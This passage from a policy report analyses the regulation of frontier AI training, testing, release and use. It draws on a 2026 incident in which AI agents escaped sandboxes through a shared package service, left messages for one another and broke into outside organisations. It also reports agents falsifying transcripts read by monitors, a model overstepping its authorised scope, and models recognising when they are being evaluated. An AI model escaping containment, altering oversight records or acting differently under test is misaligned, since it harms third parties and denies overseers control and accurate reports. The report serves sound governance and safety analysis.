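OpenAI called the July breach an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Other cases came to light within weeks. OpenAI described a model that escaped its sandbox during internal use and posted results on the public site GitHub against its instructions. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found break-ins going back to April, all during wrongly configured evaluations. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, mentions a similar incident at Meta and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government sites. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations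 of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of that activity may have been trivial, but the number of organisations makes it hard to treat the July breach as an outlier.

### Containment, monitoring and locks on the weights

A law that forbade only direct internet access during tests would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI's sandboxes already had no direct access. The agents reached the internet indirectly, through a service they shared. OpenAI now also prohibits indirect access for high-risk work, and puts separate controls on the sandbox and on the cluster of machines it runs on.

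Separate controls add little protection if they tend to fail together. If each of two barriers fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000. If both depend on the same package service, a single flaw can defeat both, and the combined failure rate may be close to one in 100. An inspector should therefore check what the barriers have in common as well as how many there are.

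Limits on agents' tools can remove the source of a danger. For example, a developer could give each sandbox its own fixed copy of the packages it needs, instead of connecting it to a shared package service. Agents could then no longer use that service to leave notes for one another or to escape the sandbox. However, some tasks would fail because they needed a package that nobody had thought to include, and researchers would have to spend time adding it.

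Monitoring is needed because barriers fail. No staff could read everything thousands of agents write, so OpenAI uses software to examine their actions and their *chain of thought*, the working notes a model produces before it acts. Until July, the company mostly monitored agents used for internal coding and monitored much less of its research. It says its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but a known attack is easier to catch than a new one.

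People also have to act on an alarm. On 27 June the alarm worked, but people let the run continue. OpenAI's new procedure gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and otherwise expects them to pause the activity. Such a rule depends on a low rate of false alarms. If a laboratory runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert in one session out of 1,000, staff will receive 100 false alarms a day, or one every 14 minutes, and will get tired and start to dismiss alerts without investigating them. At one in 10,000, there are ten false alarms a day, and staff can investigate each of them properly.

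Agents may also falsify the records that monitors read. METR found that in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents made the record show a different command from the one they had run, though only on a small scale. A legal duty to monitor should therefore require records that agents cannot alter, such as logs of network traffic kept on separate machines.

Those machines can help protect weights too. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes. A thief could copy that over a connection of one gigabit a second in about four and a half hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights at one megabit a second, the same theft would take about 185 days. The cap would not stop an employee who walked out with a disk, so developers also need to control who can enter the building and who can read the files. They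 now have to guard against AI agents as well as outsiders and employees. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over a cluster of OpenAI's own machines.

The last kind of restriction sets conditions for continuing a training run. The developer examines the model at intervals and stops or changes the run if it finds certain behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that had produced the July prototype. During training, unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply. A check halfway through might have caught this. The prototype had also trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were open, and its agents built a new board in July. This suggests, but does not prove, that a containment failure in training can teach a model habits that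 it later shows in tests.

### Which laws applied

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before release, so it probably did not cover the prototype at all. A recital adds that the Act's duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this would exempt an unreleased model that writes the code for a commercial product, or one that is used to train a smaller model on sale.

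The Act's duties for a model headed to market begin before release. The provider's duties include notifying the Commission when training is going to pass 10^25 operations, assessing risks that arise from development, and protecting the model and its infrastructure. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the Union and above the threshold, as seems likely, these duties covered it. European law therefore probably covered the model that did less of the damage in the test but not the one that did more.

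California's law covers more of what developers do internally, but mostly requires them to describe it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses a model before using it extensively inside the company, secures unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders, and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the duty to publish a report on each new model begins at deployment. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) adds that the developer must send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that these summaries are confidential.

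*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large developer to follow its own framework but sets no standard for a sandbox. It states that its aim is more transparency, and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

OpenAI did not have to report the breach either, according to the official responsible, who told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first is right for a loss of control, because amendments had limited that category to cases of actual harm. The second is doubtful, because the exclusion belongs to a separate category, for models that deceive their developer, and applies to evaluations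 designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, and the agents falsified transcripts on their own initiative. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, so the official may be right anyway. California's attorney general is investigating.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor who arrived in June might have asked about the message board, but yearly audits could easily have missed events that lasted two months.

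The pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would most clearly cover internal use. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A large developer's framework would have to cover the decision to use a model internally, and the developer would have to comply with the framework. The bill would also count loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. But it does not define loss of control, and OpenAI could have argued that agents still pursuing their assigned test were disobedient rather than out of control. The framework would cover only dangers to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property, far more harm than Hugging Face is known to have suffered.

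| Stage | EU AI Act, in force | California's law, in force | FRONTIER Act, bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice above 10^25; risk and security duties for models meant for the market | Published framework | Published framework, audited yearly |
| Testing a prototype kept in-house | Probably none | Published framework | Published framework, audited yearly |
| Other internal use | None if purely internal | Framework, and confidential risk summaries | Framework must cover the decision to use the model |
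| Escape that injures nobody | Depends on whether the Act covers the model | No report, according to the state | Critical safety incident |
| Release | Full duties | Public report | Public report |

Ordinary criminal law does not easily fill the gaps. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. But the Act generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

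Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and security throughout development. Both requirements would have applied to the July test whether or not OpenAI ever sold the prototype.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training although no law required them to. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned runs remained on hold while smaller runs, evaluations and work on products continued. OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed scaling so that its safeguards could stay ahead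 of the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and internal work in which those models used tools.

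The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this second pause ended on 1 October, when training resumed with internet access blocked. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

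METR and Redwood announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The pauses show that a developer can stop a frontier training run at short notice and restart it without ruining the project. This weakens the claim that a legal power to order a pause would be unworkable. But the pauses also raise doubts about whether the developer should decide when to resume. OpenAI judged its defences good enough on 7 July and again in late August, and both times a model got past them within about three weeks.

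### Safety cases

In September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a *safety case* before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a regulator who finds the argument unconvincing does not have to prove that anything will go wrong.

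For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent can affect systems outside the laboratory. The developer would break this down into smaller claims: that agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop the run before it caused any damage. Each would need its own evidence, such as the results of a simulated escape, the monitors' rate of missed attacks, and a timed shutdown.

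On 7 July OpenAI could have claimed that it had patched the known flaws and removed the shared login details from new work. A reviewer would have wanted to know why agents had attacked the package service and whether they would try again. To answer honestly, somebody would have had to read the message board. The review might have delayed the restart by a few days, and would quite possibly have prevented the breach.

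But a safety case can only cover risks its author knows about. If OpenAI's managers did not know about the board, they could not have mentioned it, and a reviewer who saw only their document might have approved it. The company would also choose the tests and write up the results. A legal requirement would therefore need to give outside reviewers access to the systems and the raw records, and let them run their own attacks. It would also need to cover runs that last for months, because the model at the end will differ from the one the developer described at the start. It would be sensible to require a new case when the developer connects the model to more tools, or when the model's measured abilities pass a level named in the old case.

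### The burden on harmless research

Critics of such rules say that legislators should punish harmful uses and leave research alone, since most experiments harm nobody. They are right about most research. A university group that trains a small model to classify galaxies, on a machine that runs no AI agents, should not have to write a safety case, and a compute threshold would exempt it.

The argument is much weaker for frontier agents with tools. Hugging Face was not a customer of the prototype and had not agreed to take part in the test, and under a rule about uses there would have been no user to punish. Regulating only research that looks dangerous would not help much either, because the first attempt to escape came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet.

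Rules could also do harm by impeding safety research. If a law required every safeguard to stay on during tests, developers could not measure what their models can do without them. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the company's commercial products. That is good for customers, but a laboratory that tested only in this way would learn little about what happens when those protections fail. The law should instead require developers to contain tests more securely when they remove safeguards.

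Smaller companies can fairly object to the cost. OpenAI can pay for a security team that answers alarms day and night, and it may not object if its rivals have to pay for one too. A regulator could reduce the burden on smaller companies by basing the duties on what the agents can reach. A company that trains on machines with no outside connection would only have to show that the isolation works, while one that lets its agents browse the web or share services would need constant monitoring and a tested way to stop them. Isolated training would then be cheaper as well as safer, although some kinds of training require a live connection.

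## Setting conditions for release

After training and testing a model, its developer must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which functions. A government that wants some control over that decision can require a licence, make the developer write and follow a public safety framework, or test the model before customers get it. The developer can also release the model in stages, starting with a few trusted customers.

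| Approach | What happens before release | Who takes the final decision | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | An authority examines the model or its developer | The authority | China's registration of public chatbots (in force) |
| Published framework | The developer assesses the model against its own criteria | The developer | California's law (in force); New York's law (from 1 January 2027) |
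| Government testing | Officials examine the model for a limited time | The developer | US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) |
| Staged access | Selected customers get the model, or its riskiest functions, first | Usually the developer | GPT-6 Astra (company decision) |

### The 2023 case for licensing

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that the most capable models may need a licence because ordinary penalties come too late. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice in tests. Once a model is released, its developer cannot easily prevent misuse, since the same ability often has both good and bad uses. Capabilities also spread quickly. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week, and a regulator could not have recovered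 them by fining someone.

Under the proposal, a developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and would keep the licence only while meeting safety standards. The paper compared this to medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. It also considered a licence for development, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. The precedent is experimental aircraft, which in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights and fly under special restrictions.

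The conditions would depend on the assessed risk:

| Result of the assessment | Example from the paper | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra conditions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on passing the weights to risky parties |
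| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some uses |
| Severe risks the developer cannot reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; secure the model and consider deleting it |

Anderljung and colleagues supported licensing only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. That concern is weaker now that OpenAI has rated its model GPT-6 Astra at the highest danger level for hacking in its safety framework.

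The comparison with medicines is only partly convincing. A drug regulator approves one substance for a stated condition at a stated dose, and the patients in the trial resemble the patients who will take it. A general-purpose model has no stated condition, so an authority that tried to approve it for a specific use would face the same difficulty as the drafters of the AI Act in 2021. It would have to base the licence on particular dangers instead, as in the table. Experimental aircraft are a better precedent. The authority generally keeps such an aircraft away from densely populated areas while people find out whether it is safe, without certifying that it is.

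### Three objections to licensing

The first objection is about market power. An application costs much the same whether the applicant is large or small, so licences favour companies that already have lawyers and a product on sale. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that licensing could concentrate power, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers and powers to stop abuses of dominance. Contributors to their paper included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which a barrier to entry would protect, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim. A high compute threshold removes most of the problem for small firms, because a company that can afford a frontier training run can afford an application. Delay is harder to fix, because established rivals may improve their products while a challenger waits six months for approval.

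Licensing also requires reliable tests. The 2023 paper said that methods for finding dangerous capabilities were at an early stage, relied heavily on the tester's judgement, and varied from model to model. The methods have improved in some ways, but the systems have changed too. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight, according to Sayash Kapoor, a researcher interviewed for the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way. If an authority grants a licence based on weak tests, the public may treat it as a guarantee, and the developer may cite it in court.

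Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. An authority without its own experts has to rely on the applicant's and may come to see the risks as the applicant does, a problem political scientists call *regulatory capture*. The federal centre that tests AI models in the United States has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Training a single leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. More funding could solve much of this, but it cannot quickly fix weak tests, which are therefore the better reason to hesitate over licences.

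China comes closest to a licensing system. Under its Interim Measures of 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, officials decide which chatbots may launch. They focus largely on a chatbot's output, including on politics, so the system is weak evidence of how an authority would judge a model's ability to hack or to help make weapons.

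In the United States, a draft bill from Anthropic would instead put the burden of proof on the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to stop a release only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Doubt about a model would count in the developer's favour, unlike under a licence, and a real but non-imminent danger would not be enough to stop a release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

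### One model on its way to market

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a general licence to release a frontier model. A hypothetical Californian company can illustrate the duties that currently apply. It has annual revenue of $2 billion and has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell it in both the EU and the US.

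In Europe, the work begins before training, when the company notifies the European Commission that the model will pass 10^25 operations. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, it then has four weeks to finalize its safety framework, which sets out how the company will assess the model and what would make a risk unacceptable.

*Article 53* of the AI Act applies to every general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source ones. The company must write technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* also requires the company to evaluate the model (including by attacking it as an adversary would), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model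 and its infrastructure.

The Code turns Article 55 into a sequence of steps, beginning with *risk identification*. The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks that its particular model might pose.

The next step is *evaluation*, in which testers try to bring out the model's full capabilities, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless. Outside evaluators also normally take part.

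The company then compares the results with its *acceptance criteria*. Suppose its framework treats a model as biologically dangerous if novices using it can complete half of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. The company adds a safety margin of 10 percentage points, so it will accept a success rate of up to 40 per cent. In 200 attempts the novices succeed 76 times, or 38 per cent, and the model passes. But with a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 31 to 45 per cent. A more cautious company would have counted the same result as a failure. The Code requires a margin that allows for uncertainty, but the company chooses the tasks, the limit and the size of the margin.

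If the risk is unacceptable, the company cannot go ahead as planned. It can add safeguards and assess the model again, limit access to vetted users, or keep the model off the market. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes a *model report* for the Commission's AI Office that explains why the risk is acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold. The report is due by the time of release, though in limited cases the company can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later. The AI Office reads the report but does not have to approve it before release.

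The company's duties in California involve less contact with officials. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires it to publish a framework that sets out its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it weighs them when deciding on release. By the time it deploys the model, it must also publish a *transparency report*. New York has copied the format, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the contents: the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Because its revenue is above $500 million, the company must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them.

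SB 53 does not set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. It requires each developer to follow a framework that the developer writes itself. A developer that promises to stop at a clearly defined danger can break the law by carrying on, but it can hardly break the law if it promises only to "consider" the danger. This gives developers a reason to make vague promises, unless customers, journalists or competitors punish them for it.

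New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, went further and prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended act removes this prohibition, along with the requirement for a yearly outside audit. The prohibition would have made New York the only one of these states to set a condition on the model itself as well as on the paperwork. Companies could fairly complain that "unreasonable" is vague, although courts have long applied the word to careless drivers and manufacturers.

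From 1 January 2027 the company can therefore use much the same documents in New York as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists familiar duties to secure unreleased weights and to manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. The company must publish and justify any change to its framework within 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. New York also adds an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, where large developers must register, and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains.

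### How specific the conditions should be

As with safeguards, fixed rules for release are easier to check, while general principles adapt better to new technology. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, sets fixed numbers. Testers must put at least 1,000 questions to a chatbot, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. A company therefore knows exactly when it has passed, but it can also train the chatbot for the test. A pass mark for single answers is also of little use for judging an agent that works for hours.

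Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with principles, such as a duty to release only safe models, and making the requirements more specific over time. They reason that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are still developing, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They accept that some requirements could be rules from the start. Deadlines for reports are an obvious candidate, because a limit such as 72 hours is clear even when the model is poorly understood.

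Schuett and colleagues attach conditions to their recommendation. Because developers' interests differ from the public's, regulators and outside experts must closely watch how developers apply the principles, and governments must urgently build up the staff to do so. They also assume that officials are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules for them. California has adopted the flexible part of this approach without much of the supervision. The EU comes closer to the full recommendation, since the AI Office receives the developer's reasoning and can question it. Where a government will not pay for supervision, simple rules are the better choice.

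### Thirty days for the government

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026) invites developers to let the government examine a model before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and later to the public.

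The order does not require developers to take part, and it creates no power to block a model. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The NSA could tell a developer on day 30 that its model was dangerous, and the developer could release it on day 31 without breaching the order. Even so, a warning from the NSA would be hard to ignore, particularly for a company that sells to the government.

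An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). A month is enough for a set of hacking tests but too short for a careful study of whether novices can use a model to do laboratory work, and it leaves little time to correct what the testers find. Officials have asked companies for models as close to release as possible, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Testers then see what customers will get, but the developer learns of flaws when they are most expensive to fix.

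The same sources said that the resulting framework applies only to closed models and does not define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk. During the review, developers would keep models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log who uses them. Leaving out open-weight models is a serious gap because developers cannot recall them after release.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. The framework was finished in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It also noted that there are no public criteria for trusted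 partners. A bank with early access can search its own software for security holes before criminals have the same tool, but a bank without access cannot find out why it was left out. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for partners. Test questions are reasonably kept secret because developers could train on them, but that reason does not apply to the criteria for trusted partners.

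The Commerce Department has its own testing centre. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the centre has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release. It could provide a second opinion, but according to the Associated Press it has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research, and has recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and influence.

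### The two Astra decisions

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives some idea of what release conditions can achieve. On 1 September the company classified it as its first model at the Critical level for hacking, according to *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities, though OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

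This is staged access, which the Code of Practice lists among the safeguards a developer can use. It lets most customers have a useful model while a few defenders find and repair security holes. The developer can learn from a small group's experience before admitting a larger one, and can close access again if something goes wrong. How well this works depends on the vetting of testers and the filters on the public version. It also gives defenders only limited time, because other developers will eventually release models with similar abilities.

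Staged access works less well when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, because choosing trustworthy customers does not prevent attacks they did not request. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out an unrequested simulated attack on the software supply chain, against targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The simulation harmed nobody, and OpenAI's filters might have stopped many of the attacks.

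GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, had this second kind of problem. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. Internal tests can therefore stop a commercially important release, contrary to the suspicion that companies always find a reason to go ahead.

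It is less clear whether other developers would do the same, or whether OpenAI would do it again. OpenAI made the decision two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, while politicians and journalists were watching. No American law obliged it to stop, beyond whatever its own framework said. Outsiders do not know how often GPT-6.1 overstepped its authority, or why that was too much when Astra was released despite its behaviour in the British tests. If developers had to publish the limit in advance and the result afterwards, others could judge whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to both models.

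### What tests before release miss

Even an honest, well-funded test covers only a small part of how a model will be used after release. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. A developer that checks 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. If customers then hold 100 million conversations a day, the dangerous behaviour will occur about 100 times a day.

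Because customers can add to a model's abilities after release, Anderljung and colleagues recommended a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months and before each large update.

Old tests lose value because their questions end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Test makers respond by writing new questions and keeping them private. One such test, DualChem, from Scale AI and the Commerce Department's testing centre, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Even when models recognised that a question could be dangerous, they usually answered it. A test containing only openly harmful requests would have missed this.

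A harder problem, which Cohen and colleagues raised about planning agents, arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though it will not necessarily do so.

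A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly affect a release decision. If a model oversteps its authority in 2 per cent of real jobs, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will measure a rate of 0.4 per cent. They could correct the figure if they knew how often the model had recognised the test, but a model that conceals its misconduct may also conceal that it recognised the test. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real customers' tasks in a sealed environment. They can also compare a model's conduct in tests with its conduct among a small first group of users, and wait until the two match before admitting more.

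## Restricting uses and users

Once a model is on sale, its developer no longer decides what people do with it. A government can still forbid particular uses, attach duties to other uses, or bar some people, such as children, from certain functions. Providers can impose similar restrictions through their contracts and their control over accounts.

### Prohibited uses in the European Union

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits a short list of practices, whichever model someone uses for them. These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025:

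- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are likely to
- exploiting a person's age, disability or poverty with the same result
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
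- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person

Since 2 December 2026 the list has also included non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

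Some of these rules are easy to apply. For example, a call centre breaks the rule on emotions if it uses a model to judge from employees' voices whether they are cheerful enough. The rule on manipulation is harder to apply. A chatbot that begs a lonely user not to log off is plainly manipulative, but an authority would also have to show that it distorted the user's behaviour and that significant harm was likely.

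### One model in three jobs

Most sensitive uses remain legal in the Union but carry duties. In the earlier example of the laboratory, the software firm and the supermarket chain, the laboratory's duties as provider of the model stay the same however customers use it. But the duties for each system depend on who builds it and for what purpose.

If the laboratory also offers the model to the public as a chat app, it becomes the provider of that system too. Casual chat is not a high-risk use, so the main extra duty is to tell users they are dealing with AI. People who chat for private reasons have no duties. Under the amendments of July 2026, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the model, as The Legal 500 notes, so a single authority can examine both the model and the system.

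The software firm's tool ranks job applicants, and recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. As the provider, the firm will have to manage the tool's risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether it complies before selling it. The supermarket chain, as the deployer, will have to follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

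A tool that ranks job applicants is still high-risk if a manager approves each ranking. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not remove them from that category, according to The Legal 500. The Act exempts tools that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format. But the exemption never covers tools that profile people, for example by predicting which applicants will perform best.

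The software firm needs information that only the laboratory has, such as whether a model update might change the rankings. Article 25, as amended, requires written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components. It also specifies the information, technical access and help that an initial provider must give to a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

A company can become a provider without meaning to. Suppose that, instead of buying the recruitment tool, the supermarket chain's personnel department pastes 400 CVs into the general chat app and asks for the best 20. Wang and colleagues point out that a deployer legally becomes a provider if it changes a system's purpose or substantially modifies the system. The chain would then have to do the risk management, documentation and assessment that the software firm would otherwise have done, for a model the chain cannot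 inspect. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also exempted the laboratory from handing over its documentation if the laboratory had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Without this rule, employers could avoid the duties by using a product that nobody sold for recruitment. But the rule puts the heaviest duties on the company least able to perform them. Careful employers will probably buy purpose-built tools, while careless ones keep using the chat app without complying.

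In the third use, another firm adapts the model to recommend treatments to hospital doctors. Software sold for that purpose is normally a medical device, which an outside body must assess, and the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in addition to medical device law. The firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A patient who asks the general chat app the same question at home has no duties as a deployer, and the laboratory can say it never intended the app as a medical device.

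Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites a study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked chatbots for mental health advice. Of those, 91.7 per cent found the advice helpful, though this does not establish that it was sound.

| Use | Provider of the system | Deployer | Main duties on the system | Apply from |
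|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat in the laboratory's app | Laboratory | None, if private | Tell users it is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ranking applicants with the recruitment tool | Software firm | Supermarket chain | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Ranking applicants with the chat app | Supermarket chain | Supermarket chain | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Advising doctors with the medical tool | Medical software firm | Hospital | High-risk duties and device law | 2 August 2028 |
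| Advising a patient through the chat app | Laboratory | None | Tell users it is AI | 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The amendments postponed them because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

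A system already on the market on the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm could therefore gain the exemption by rushing a recruitment tool onto the market in November 2027. The exemption may not last long if the tool is built on a general-purpose model, because laboratories replace their models often and switching to a very different one would arguably be a significant change in design.

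Until then, older law partly fills the gap. The GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A model's ranking of job applicants may also count as one if the employer interviews only the top 20.

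### Dismissals in California

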